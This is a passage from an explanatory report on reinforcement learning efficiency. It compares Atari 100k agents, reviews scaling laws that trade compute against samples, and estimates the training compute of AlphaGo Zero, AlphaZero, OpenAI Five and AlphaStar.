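The three averages rank the agents differently. BBF has a higher mean and interquartile mean than EfficientZero but a lower median, which is below human level. DIAMOND has a higher mean than DreamerV3 but a much lower median. A few games also inflate the means. EfficientZero scores about 1,430% in Breakout, which alone adds 55 points to its mean.

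BBF's main advantage over EfficientZero is that it needs less compute to train. Schwarzer and colleagues report that BBF trains in about six hours on one GPU, or ten hours when two runs share an Nvidia A100. Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero in seven hours on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours. Schwarzer and colleagues give eight and a half hours for the same setup, or 34 GPU-hours, plus about 512 CPU cores. BBF therefore reaches a similar interquartile mean with less than a quarter of the GPU time.

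World models vary much more in the GPU time they need. IRIS takes a week on half an A100, or 84 GPU-hours. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 168 hours, apparently counting the full week, and lists DIAMOND at 98 hours on an A100 and STORM at seven. The paper's own agent, also called JEDI, applies diffusion to a compressed code with one-twelfth as many numbers as the image, which cuts the time to 38 hours. It performs about as well as DIAMOND on average, although the paper reports the better of two settings for each game. At the low end, the world model in *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) trains in an hour and a half on an A100.

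A full test of five runs on each of 26 games takes about 650 A100-hours for BBF and nearly 13,000 for DIAMOND.

Newer agents do not always score higher on this test. Liu and colleagues report a mean of 93% for their 2026 agent, which they designed for many kinds of tasks, compared with 125% for DreamerV3. DreamerV3's score also varies by source. Wang and colleagues list 112%, and Peng and colleagues measured 115%.

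### Larger networks and ensembles

BBF showed that a larger network can help. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox tested whether an even larger one would do better. They increased BBF's size about fivefold, either by making every layer five times wider or by training an ensemble of five BBF networks that pool their value estimates.

Each network in the ensemble has its own replay buffer, so the five make somewhat different errors. Averaging their estimates cancels some of these errors, which gives all five more accurate training targets. However, computing the targets takes 25 passes where BBF needs one, because each of the five networks has to evaluate the samples of all five.

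| Agent (replay ratio 2) | Parameters | IQM (%) | GPU time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 84 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five | 195 million | 96 | 8.1 |
| Widened BBF | 210 million | 72 | 14.0 |

The widened network took 14 times as much GPU time and did worse, probably because it overfitted. However, the researchers kept BBF's original settings, and a wider network might do better with different ones, just as BBF's own network only worked with the right precautions.

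Training BBF more, by raising its replay ratio, gave a larger gain than the ensemble for about half the extra compute, although the scores come from different teams. BBF takes about four times as long at replay ratio 8 as at replay ratio 2, and Schwarzer and colleagues' version reached 105% at the higher ratio. The two methods could be combined, and Feigenbaum and colleagues expect the ensemble to benefit from a higher replay ratio too.

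### Easier games and short training

The 26 games leave out most of the ones that held agents back on the full set, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Venture, Skiing and Solaris. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the selection as games that need no advanced exploration or memory. Private Eye is an exception, and agents have made negligible progress on it. The human tester scored 69,571, while BBF scored 41 and EfficientZero V2 scored 100.

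The test also has no sticky actions. Schwarzer and colleagues added them and tested BBF on 55 games. The sticky actions made little difference, but the 29 additional games were much harder than the original 26. They were also harder for DQN, and BBF with 400,000 frames roughly matched DQN with 200 million on both groups of games.

That 500-fold reduction equals about nine halvings in a little over eight years, or one every 11 months. Dorner had found the same rate for matching DQN's median score between 2015 and 2019. The number of training examples processed fell only about 16-fold, from 400 million for DQN to about 26 million for BBF, and BBF passes each one through a much larger network.

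Good results at 100,000 steps do not guarantee good results later. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained three agents for a million steps at replay ratio 2, SR-SPR's lead over SPR faded, while BBF stayed ahead of both. Wang and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2's advantage also narrows with more experience, and Korkmaz found that older and newer algorithms can swap places in the rankings between short and long training. Atari 100k is therefore a poor guide to which method would set a record with unlimited play. It is better suited to tasks where experience is hard to collect, such as training a physical robot.

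### Is "human-level efficiency" a fair description?

The subtitle of *Bigger, Better, Faster* refers to "human-level efficiency" because the professional tester also practised each game for about two hours. But an adult who sees a new Atari game already recognises balls, ladders and enemies, expects things to fall and knows that the goal is to score points. The network starts with random weights and learns more in its two hours than the tester did, because it has to learn even to tell objects from the background.

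The comparison also does not show how quickly the tester learned. The reference scores were recorded after the practice period, and the tester may have reached that level within minutes. An agent that matches the score after two hours has used about as much experience as the tester was given, but possibly far more than the tester needed. Comparing their learning speeds would require scores for both at several points during practice.

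How much prior knowledge should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. A test of how well an algorithm learns from scratch should compare it with a learner who also lacks that knowledge, which rules out adults. When the choice is whether to train a machine or a person for a new task, a person's existing knowledge is a real advantage because it reduces how much more experience they will need.

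The agents have advantages of their own. Researchers developed them over many runs on the same games, and those runs don't count towards the two hours. BBF can also replay each moment about 250 times. Like DQN, EfficientZero gets a training signal whenever it loses a life. Its games can last 30 minutes, against five for the tester, and the extra time alone can raise some scores.

An agent that reaches human level on average can still score far below it in individual games. BBF outscores the tester in 12 of the 26 games but reaches only 14% of the human level in Alien and 3% in Seaquest. With each game's score capped at 100%, BBF averages 66%. EfficientZero V2 beats the tester in 15 games, more than any other agent in the table, but scores zero in Freeway, where even DER scores 21 points and the tester 30.

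## Can compute be traded for samples at a predictable rate?

An agent can reach the same score with less experience by doing more computation on that experience, either through more updates per sample, as in BBF, or through a larger network. Since 2023, several groups have fitted formulas to this trade-off. In one set of tests on simulated robots, a formula predicted the samples needed with an average error of 18% when researchers extrapolated to as much as twice the fitted settings. However, the constants differ from task to task, and forecasts for runs a hundred times larger than the fitted ones were too high.

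### The frontier between samples and compute

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, trained agents that estimate the value of actions, as DQN does, at different replay ratios. The number of samples needed to reach a fixed score followed this formula:

samples = D_min + (b / σ)^a

Here σ is the replay ratio, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. D_min is the number of samples the agent would need even if it could replay each one without limit. For HalfCheetah, the two-legged running task, the fitted formula is 78,000 × (1 + (4.02 / σ)^0.69).

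Compute depends on the same quantities:

compute = 10 × weights × examples per update × σ × samples

The factor is 10 instead of the usual 6 (2 × 3) because each update requires two extra forward passes. For this task's 150,000-weight network, the two formulas give the following trade-off.

| Replay ratio | Examples per update | Samples | Training compute (FLOP) | Total cost if a sample costs 5 billion FLOP |
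|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 522 | 407,000 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 21.9 × 10^14 |
| 1 | 415 | 282,000 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 15.8 × 10^14 |
| 2 | 330 | 204,000 | 2.0 × 10^14 | 12.2 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 263 | 156,000 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 10.3 × 10^14 |
| 8 | 209 | 127,000 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 9.5 × 10^14 |
| 16 | 166 | 108,000 | 4.3 × 10^14 | 9.7 × 10^14 |

These points lie on a frontier, so using fewer samples with this algorithm and network means using more compute. Raising the ratio from 1 to 8 cuts samples by 55% and increases compute by 81%. Raising it further to 16 cuts only another 15% of the samples and takes 36% more compute. Lowering the ratio from 1 to 0.5 takes 44% more samples and cuts compute by only 9%.

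The best ratio depends on how much compute each sample is assumed to require. Rybkin and colleagues counted each sample on these tasks as 5 billion FLOP, to reflect the time the simulator takes. Under that assumption, a ratio of 8 gives the lowest total of training and sample FLOP among the six. If each sample counts for a tenth as much, the best ratio is 2. For a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once, they used ratios between 1/65,536 and 1/1,024. *FlashSAC* (2026) reports a similar pattern for simulated robots, where fewer updates per sample, combined with larger batches and networks, shortened training time.

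Rybkin and colleagues fitted the formula for HalfCheetah and three similar tasks at ratios from 1 to 8, then tested it at 0.5 and 16. The predictions were accurate, but only because the researchers also adjusted other settings. Each doubling of the ratio required about 20% fewer examples per update and a learning rate about 19% lower. Frequent updates on large batches show the network the same samples too often, so it overfits. A high learning rate makes the weights grow, which makes it harder for the network to fit later targets, a problem known as plasticity loss. When the researchers tuned the settings at one ratio and kept them for all the others, as is common, the agents needed more samples, especially at high ratios.

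### Why raw scores do not follow a power law

Predicting how much a score will improve with more compute is harder than predicting the compute needed to reach a given score. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) illustrates this with StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter. The agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The score therefore rises unevenly during training, even if the agent's skill improves steadily.

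They solved this by measuring performance in units of compute. They trained a family of networks that differed only in size and defined an agent's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute any network in the family needs to reach the same score. If it takes at least 10^16 FLOP to train a network in the family to average 20 points, then any agent that averages 20 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^16 FLOP, even if its own training took three times as much.

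Intrinsic performance, I, depends on the number of weights N and the number of samples E:

I^(−β) = (N₀ / N)^a + (E₀ / E)^b

N₀, E₀, a and b are fitted constants, and β follows from 1/β = 1/a + 1/b. The two terms on the right measure how much the network's size and its lack of experience limit performance. With more training, the experience term shrinks towards zero, and performance levels off at a limit set by the network's size.

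For the hard version of StarPilot, a is 0.453 and b is 0.533. From these exponents one can calculate the effect of using a network larger or smaller than the most compute-efficient one for a given score.

| Network size | Samples needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Never reaches the score | – |
| Half | 2.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Most efficient | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 0.60 times | 1.2 times |
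| Four times | 0.44 times | 1.8 times |
| Unlimited | 0.23 times | Unlimited |

A network somewhat larger than the optimum saves many samples for little extra compute, while one that is too small wastes both. But a larger network can replace only part of the training experience. Hilton and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million samples to average about 20 points, roughly 10,000 times as many as a person needs when playing a slowed-down version of the game. They did not consider this a fair comparison because people already know so much.

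The formula also gives the best way to divide additional compute between network size and samples. On hard StarPilot, ten times the compute calls for a network about 3.5 times as large and 2.9 times as many samples. The most efficient network size on that task grew as compute to the power 0.54. The exponent ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 across all the tasks, which included two other arcade-style games and a one-against-one version of Dota 2. Careful measurements for language models give an exponent near 0.5. Hilton and colleagues warned against relying on their exact values because they compared different points in a single training run instead of tuning a separate run for each amount of compute, and they trained each Dota 2 network only once.

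Running the game also takes compute, and the researchers extended the formula to include it. If one simulator step takes as much compute as a network with 100,000 weights, using a much smaller network usually increases total compute, because each step takes only slightly less compute and the agent needs many more steps.

Intrinsic performance follows a power law in compute by definition, and it can be converted into a game score only if some network in the family has already reached that score. Researchers can use it to decide how to divide a larger compute budget between network size and samples, but not to predict the resulting score.

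### What a longer horizon changes

To be compute-efficient, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on a simple task of labelling handwritten digits. Hilton and colleagues suspected that much of the difference came from the tasks' horizons, roughly how far ahead the agent must look to judge an action.

They tested this on the digit task because they could change its horizon without changing anything else. At each step the agent sees a random digit and immediately gets one point if it labels the digit correctly. The label has no effect on later digits, so an ideal learner would consider only the immediate reward. The researchers varied the horizon by setting the discount factor to γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon in steps. At h = 1, γ is 0 and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, so each label also gets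 credit for hundreds of later rewards that it did not affect.

This misplaced credit is noise, and its variance grows almost in proportion to h. Averaging over proportionally more samples cancels it out. The number of samples needed should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon:

samples = A + B × h

If A were 1 million and B were 10,000, the agent would need 2 million samples at a horizon of 100 and 3 million at 200. The samples needed for 99% accuracy followed this linear pattern closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks. Once the horizon is long enough for B times the horizon to be much larger than A, doubling the horizon roughly doubles the samples and compute needed for a network of a given size. The exponent that links the best network size to compute should stay the same as the horizon changes.

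That result matters for some forecasts of advanced AI, but it covers only the noise that comes from looking further ahead. In most games, unlike in the digit task, actions also affect which situations the agent sees later, and a distant reward may be hard to find at all.

### Splitting compute between updates and network size

Rybkin and colleagues kept the network's size fixed, while Hilton and colleagues did not vary the replay ratio. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, combined the two:

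samples = D_min + (a / σ)^α + (b / N)^β

The constants again depend on the task and the target score. Because the terms are added, a higher replay ratio σ cannot make up for a network that is too small, nor can a larger network make up for too few updates. Compute per sample is proportional to σ × N. Fu and colleagues left the number of examples per update out of this formula because a GPU processes them in parallel.

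Suppose an agent with a million weights and a replay ratio of 1 gets four times as much compute per sample. It could make four times as many updates, use a network four times larger, or double both. Applied to three of the published fits, the formula gives these sample requirements:

| Task | Original agent | Ratio × 4 | Size × 4 | Both × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Stand | 790,000 | **600,000** | 700,000 | 630,000 |
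| H1 Stand (a humanoid robot) | 660,000 | 580,000 | **390,000** | 410,000 |
| Average of six hard dog and humanoid tasks | 1,360,000 | 1,030,000 | 1,090,000 | **960,000** |

The best choice differs in each row, but doubling both is never the worst. Fu and colleagues likewise recommend starting with a larger network and a slightly higher replay ratio. At compute budgets they had not used for fitting, putting all the extra compute into updates required 26% more samples on average than their calculated split, and putting it all into network size required 11% more.

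They fitted the formula on four tasks, using replay ratios from 1 to 8 and network widths up to 2,048 units, then tested it at ratios up to 16 and widths up to 4,096. The average error was 10% on the settings used for fitting, 15% on settings in between and 18% on settings beyond the fitted range. That is good accuracy, but the tests only doubled the largest fitted values, a short extrapolation compared with the increases of 100-fold or more in record-setting runs.

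The batch size, or number of examples per update, also has to change with the network's size. Large batches hurt small networks but helped large ones. At a replay ratio of 8, the best batch size differed about 40-fold between the smallest and largest networks. Using half or twice the best size raised the number of samples needed by only around 20%.

Ordinary overfitting would be worse in large networks, so Fu and colleagues looked for another cause. They trained a separate network to copy the main network's training targets, without letting it influence the agent. When the main network was small, the copy made large errors on new data, even if the copy itself was large, but when the main network was large, even a smaller copy did fairly well. The problem was therefore mainly in the targets. A small network cannot represent different situations separately, so an update that improves its estimate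 for one can spoil the target for another. Large batches make each update fit these poor targets more closely.

Rybkin and colleagues found that, with network size fixed, the best replay ratio fell about 3.4-fold each time the combined budget for compute and samples grew tenfold. When Fu and colleagues also varied network size, they could still predict how much data and compute to use for a given budget, but not the best replay ratio and network size. Doing at least 50 runs per setting on one task did not resolve this. Many combinations performed almost equally well, so random differences between runs determined which came out on top. This is a minor problem when planning a training run, because any of those combinations would do.

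### Predicting much larger runs

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) aimed to predict performance itself. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat whose levels differ each time. Their algorithm, A2C, learns from fresh experience rather than from a replay buffer.

Instead of average scores, they used a version of Elo, the rating system for chess players. Both games are for one player, so the researchers simulated contests:

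1. Every trained agent plays the same 1,024 versions of the game, which the researchers set aside for testing.
2. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a version wins that contest. Equal scores count as half a win each.
3. A statistical model converts the win rates into ratings, with random play set to 0.

A lead of 100 rating points means winning about 64% of contests. The winning margin doesn't affect the rating, so a large bonus at the end of a level cannot distort it.

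In runs between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute raised the best agent's rating by a nearly constant amount, 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. At those rates, an agent beats one trained with a tenth of the compute about 80% of the time. A line fitted to average scores extrapolated less accurately than one fitted to ratings in StarPilot, and it did not fit the smaller runs in Craftax.

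| Game | Training compute (FLOP) | Beyond the fitted range | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the law extrapolates well over two orders of magnitude. The agents kept improving, but both of the largest runs fell about 80 points short of their predicted ratings. An agent with that shortfall would win 39% of its contests against one of the predicted strength, instead of half. The last tenfold increase in compute also raised ratings less than expected, especially in Craftax, where the gain was 98 points instead of 224. One possible reason is network size. The researchers tested several sizes at 10^18 FLOP but only the predicted one at 10^19, and a different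 size might have done better. It is unclear from these results whether the size was poorly chosen or the trend was slowing.

The largest Craftax run still raised the benchmark record from 20.6% to 54.0%. It used 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the previous record. Zheng and colleagues were trying to get the most from a compute budget, and in a fast simulator that can mean using far more samples.

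A rating only compares an agent with the others in the pool, so a forecast of 2,267 points does not predict how many enemies the agent will defeat or how deep into the dungeon it will get.

### When a smaller network is better

Zheng and colleagues measured network size by the operations spent on each frame. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.44 in StarPilot and 0.43 in Craftax. At 10^18 FLOP, the predicted size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but these errors had little effect on performance. Hilton and colleagues had found exponents of 0.54 and 0.65 for the hard and easy versions of StarPilot, using a different algorithm. So borrowing an exponent from another study is risky, even for the same game.

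The overall trend also hides a reversal in Craftax, where the larger of two networks did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15.

They suggest that the cause is the game's first level. On every other level, the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level the door is already open, but it is in the middle of a mountain and hard to reach. Agents first learned to fight. At around 3 × 10^14 FLOP they learned to reach the door and stopped fighting, because they no longer needed to. Replacing one skill with another took no extra network capacity, so the smaller network could benefit from seeing more frames for the same compute.

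Success rates for the two skills during training fit this explanation, but it remains a conjecture. Researchers use the term "ray interference" for cases where one source of reward drowns out the learning signal from another. Zheng and colleagues excluded the 10^14 FLOP runs from their Craftax fit for batch size and learning rate because of the reversal. A forecast based only on runs near such a transition could get the direction of the trend wrong.

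### Where prediction fails

Without precautions, more updates per sample can ruin an agent, although the frontier formulas are based on the assumption that they always help. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent controlling a four-legged robot collect 100 samples, updated it 100,000 times on them and then trained it normally. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further samples.

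In another test, the agent made nine updates per step and again performed poorly. A new network with random weights then learned the task quickly from the same stored experience, so the experience was good enough but the old network had lost the ability to learn from it. This is why the periodic resets used in BBF work. Resets raised SPR's interquartile mean on Atari 100k from 38% to 48%.

Precautions like these move the frontier. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy methods usually kept the replay ratio at 1 or below to avoid overfitting, while recent ones often use about 20. A frontier fitted to an older algorithm would greatly understate how far compute can replace samples today.

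A technique that helps when data is scarce may also hurt performance when data is plentiful. *WarpSAC* (2026) recommends normalization layers and a form of double Q-learning when samples are scarce, but drops both when thousands of simulators run in parallel. A law fitted to small experiments may therefore describe an algorithm that is unsuitable at large scale. On some tasks, off-policy algorithms in general may be a poor choice. *QTOP* (2026) reports that they did poorly at making a simulated humanoid follow recorded human movements, despite a lot of tuning.

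Unstable training is another weak point. Rybkin and colleagues averaged their runs and smoothed the learning curves so that scores never fall, and Fu and colleagues also removed the temporary drops after resets. Their formulas therefore estimate when an agent first reaches a score, even if its score later falls.

Hard exploration limits the trade more severely. An agent that has never scored in Montezuma's Revenge has no game rewards in its replay buffer, so it cannot learn where the first reward is by replaying the same failures. It needs new experience, which a novelty reward like Agent57's can help it find. Hilton and colleagues left exploration out of their analysis of horizons and chose games with relatively steady learning curves. On tasks where an agent may go millions of steps without a reward, the number of samples needed can depend on a few lucky discoveries, and small runs in which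 the agent never makes them cannot be used to forecast that number.

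## How large were the training runs for Go, StarCraft and Dota?

DeepMind's longest training run for the Go program AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017, roughly ten million times what the 2015 DQN needed to learn one Atari game. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, may have needed nearly as much. OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, used less than a third as much for its learning updates. These agents could use so much compute because they played against versions of themselves, so more computers could generate more experience. Strong Go play soon required less compute. KataGo, an independent program, overtook a leading replica of DeepMind's system with about one-fiftieth of the replica's GPU time.

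### Self-play

The computer opponent in Atari Pong never improves, so an agent that always beats it has little left to learn. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it gets better whenever the agent does. Self-play also doesn't require human players or records of their games.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and had only the rules of Go to work with. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its training as a loop:

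1. A neural network takes the board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, its estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play, always choosing the move with the highest value plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. Promising moves that the search has rarely tried therefore get a turn.
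3. The network evaluates the new position at the end of the line, and the program averages that value into every move that led there.
4. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search visited most.
5. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its values closer to the actual result.
6. The updated network plays the next games.

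The program plays much better with search than with the network alone, so the network always has a stronger player to imitate. In the finished program, search raised the Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185.

Self-play games don't depend on one another, so thousands of chips can play at once, but the available compute still limits the number of games. AlphaGo Zero needs 1,600 passes through its network for each move, while DQN needs one per action.

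An agent that plays only against its latest copy may also forget how to beat older strategies. AlphaGo Zero showed no sign of this. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against earlier versions of itself, and AlphaStar trained in a league where some agents learned to beat particular groups of others.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Nearly all the compute in these Go runs went into playing, so the usual operation count for training examples would miss most of it. A better formula is:

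compute = games × moves per game × simulations per move × FLOP per network pass

In the 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games with a network of 40 blocks. Each block has two layers of 3 × 3 filters, applied at all 361 points of the board. With 256 channels per layer, as in its successor AlphaZero, a pass takes about 17 billion multiply-adds, or 34 billion FLOP. For games of 150 moves and 1,600 simulations a move, the total is:

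29 million × 150 × 1,600 × 34 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The learning updates add only 0.3%. They covered 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

Game length is the main uncertainty. A typical game of Go lasts about 150 moves, but KataGo's published totals imply about 230 moves per self-play game, which would raise the estimate to 3.6 × 10^23. OpenAI's finding of a 300,000-fold increase in training compute since AlexNet implies about 1.5 × 10^23. These two figures differ by a factor of 2.4, which is within the margin of error of two or three times that OpenAI aimed for.

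A shorter, three-day run had already produced a superhuman player. It covered 4.9 million games and used a 20-block network, for about 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP. The program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It used four chips to play that match, not to train, although Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* mentions "only 4 processing units" alongside the three days of training. At 0.4 seconds a move, 4.9 million games would take over nine years if played one after another, so finishing in three days meant running more than 1,100 searches at once.

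AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a Go run of 21 million games in 34 hours, with 800 simulations per move. The run used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. With a 20-block network, the run comes to about 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

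The paper's timings support the assumed game length. If each of the 5,000 TPUs made one move every 200 milliseconds, the listed thinking time, they would have made 3.1 billion moves in 34 hours, or 146 per game. Running 5,000 TPUs for 34 hours amounts to 19 TPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives 41 TPU-years, citing the 2018 journal version of the paper, so published figures for "AlphaZero" may describe different runs.

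### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five makes around 20,000 decisions in that time. Its network chooses each action in a single pass, without searching ahead, so a much larger share of the compute goes into learning than in systems that search.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the total compute at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Training took 180 days spread over ten months, with up to 1,536 GPUs making the learning updates. Their records show that by early April 2019 the run had completed about 220,000 rounds of 32 updates, with each update using one to three million time steps of 0.133 seconds. Training used each sample about once, which implies that the agent had played for roughly 30,000 to 90,000 years, counting each team's side of a game separately.

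The margin of error is small because OpenAI counted the operations in its own code, but the count covers only the learning updates, which accounted for about 30% of the project's computing cost. Another 30% went to GPUs used to choose actions during games, 30% to processors running the game, and the rest to overhead. A learning update takes about three times as much compute as the pass that chooses an action, so including those passes would raise the total by about a third, to 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The published figure also leaves out work done before the team last restarted training from scratch.

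OpenAI simplified Dota in ways that made training less demanding. The agent received about 16,000 numbers describing the game instead of screen images, because drawing every frame would have multiplied the compute needed. The agent also played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

The estimate for AlphaStar is much less certain. Lyzhov, in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), calculated it from chip time:

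12 agents × 44 days × 86,400 seconds × 32 TPUs × 420 trillion FLOP per second × 33% ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

The speed of 420 trillion operations a second is that of a third-generation TPU board, which carries several chips. A commenter objected that the 32 TPUs were chips, not boards, and corrected the total to 6 × 10^22.

Another commenter cited an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24, based on a DeepMind blog post about a previous version. That calculation assumed 600 agents each trained on 16 TPUs for the full 14 days. Lyzhov replied that most of the 600 were saved opponents that had stopped learning, and that the league trained its agents one after another. The published estimates differ by a factor of 40, mostly because of disagreement over what counts as an agent.

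| Run | Experience | Hardware and duration | Compute (FLOP) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short | 4.9 million games | 3 days | 2.0 × 10^22 | Operation count |
| AlphaGo Zero, long | 29 million games | 40 days | 1.5–3.6 × 10^23 | Operation count; OpenAI's growth figure |
| AlphaZero (Go) | 21 million games | 5,064 TPUs, 34 hours | 4.3 × 10^22 | Operation count |
| OpenAI Five | 30,000–90,000 years | Up to 1,536 GPUs for learning, 180 days | 6.7 × 10^22, learning only | Developer's operation count |
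| AlphaStar | – | 32 TPUs for each of 12 agents, 44 days | 0.6–2.0 × 10^23 | Chip time |

AlphaStar's total is also hard to compare with the others because its training combined self-play with statistics from human games, which guided decisions such as what to build and when.

### How much did Go drive the "AI and Compute" trend?

OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The endpoints alone give almost the same rate, since compute increased 300,000-fold in the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which is 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.35 months.

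The size of the increase depended heavily on Go. Outside Go, the largest system for which OpenAI published its calculation was Google's Neural Machine Translation system, from September 2016. Training it took 79 petaflop/s-days, about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Growth up to that point was nearly as fast, with a doubling every 3.5 months. If that had remained the record until AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017, the doubling time over the whole period would have been 4.4 months.

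The trend did not continue. Lyzhov found less than one doubling in the compute of the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. The language model GPT-3, the largest run of 2020 in Lyzhov's data, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A run on the trend line in 2021 would have been about 100 times larger than GPT-3 and, by Lyzhov's estimate, would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

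Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems, whereas OpenAI had used 15. They argued that a separate group of "large-scale" systems, trained with unusually large amounts of compute, emerged in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. The table gives their doubling times for training compute in months.

| Period | All systems | Regular systems | Large-scale systems |
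|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 – December 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 (from 2015) |
| December 2017 – February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Whole period | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 (from 2015) |

OpenAI's growth rate was therefore about right for its period, even in a dataset with twice as many systems. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the apparent slowdown to mixing regular and large-scale systems. Training compute for regular systems grew at about the same rate before and after 2017, while compute for large-scale systems jumped once and then grew more slowly. They link the jump to a sharp increase in spending, and cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3.

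This explanation is plausible, but the division is partly subjective, because the researchers first picked out the large-scale systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. The fits are also noisy. Growth among all systems looks slower over the whole period than in either half, because the line fitted to the first half ends at 10^21 FLOP and the line for the second half starts at only 5 × 10^19.

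AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, a related program that also used human data, have a particularly strong influence on any trend in record-setting runs. A reader commenting on *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute* (2022), a short version of the same analysis, noted that Master had used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system and that Zero had doubled that within the year. The two programs made growth look faster in OpenAI's analysis, where they came at the end of the series, and slower in later analyses, where they came near the start.

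Sevilla and colleagues tested this by fitting the record-setting systems since 2016 with and without the two programs. Leaving them out raised the number of records from seven to nine, because later runs smaller than AlphaGo Zero's then counted as records. The fitted line also explained 93% of the variation instead of 66%. The effect on the growth rate is less clear because the paper is inconsistent. The table gives a doubling time of 7.5 months without the two programs and 8.5 months with them, but the authors write in the text that including them gives one year.

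Taken alone, game-playing systems show no reliable trend in training compute. The best estimate for 13 of them was that compute doubled every 4.5 months, but the uncertainty was so large that it might not have been growing at all. Compute depends too much on the game and on how much the developer was willing to spend for a clear trend to show.

Language models have since set new records for training compute. By late 2021, five had used more than AlphaGo Zero, and the largest, Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, had used four times as much. If the largest runs continued to double every 5.7 to 10 months, those of December 2026 would use roughly 300 to 7,500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Even at the lower end of this extrapolation, the game-playing runs would be small by current standards.

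### Did AlphaZero really use eight times less compute?

Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with eight times less compute about a year later, which would mean that the compute needed halved every four months. According to OpenAI's estimates, AlphaZero's whole run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 updates, so reaching that point took about eight times less compute (4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8).

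The two parts of this calculation appear to refer to different versions of AlphaGo Zero. The factor of 4.4 fits only the 40-day run, because AlphaZero used about twice as much compute as the three-day run. But the AlphaZero paper compares its program with the three-day version, and according to a footnote, the team did not try to reproduce the longer training.

The saving disappears in a comparison with the three-day run, which played 4.9 million games at 1,600 simulations a move. By its 390,000th update, AlphaZero would have played about 11.7 million games at 800 simulations a move. Assuming games of equal length, that is about 20% more simulations, through a network of the same size.

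A Go position can be rotated and reflected without changing its meaning, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from every position. AlphaZero gave up this advantage because the trick doesn't work in chess or shogi, and its main advance was that one method could learn all three games.

### How KataGo cut the cost

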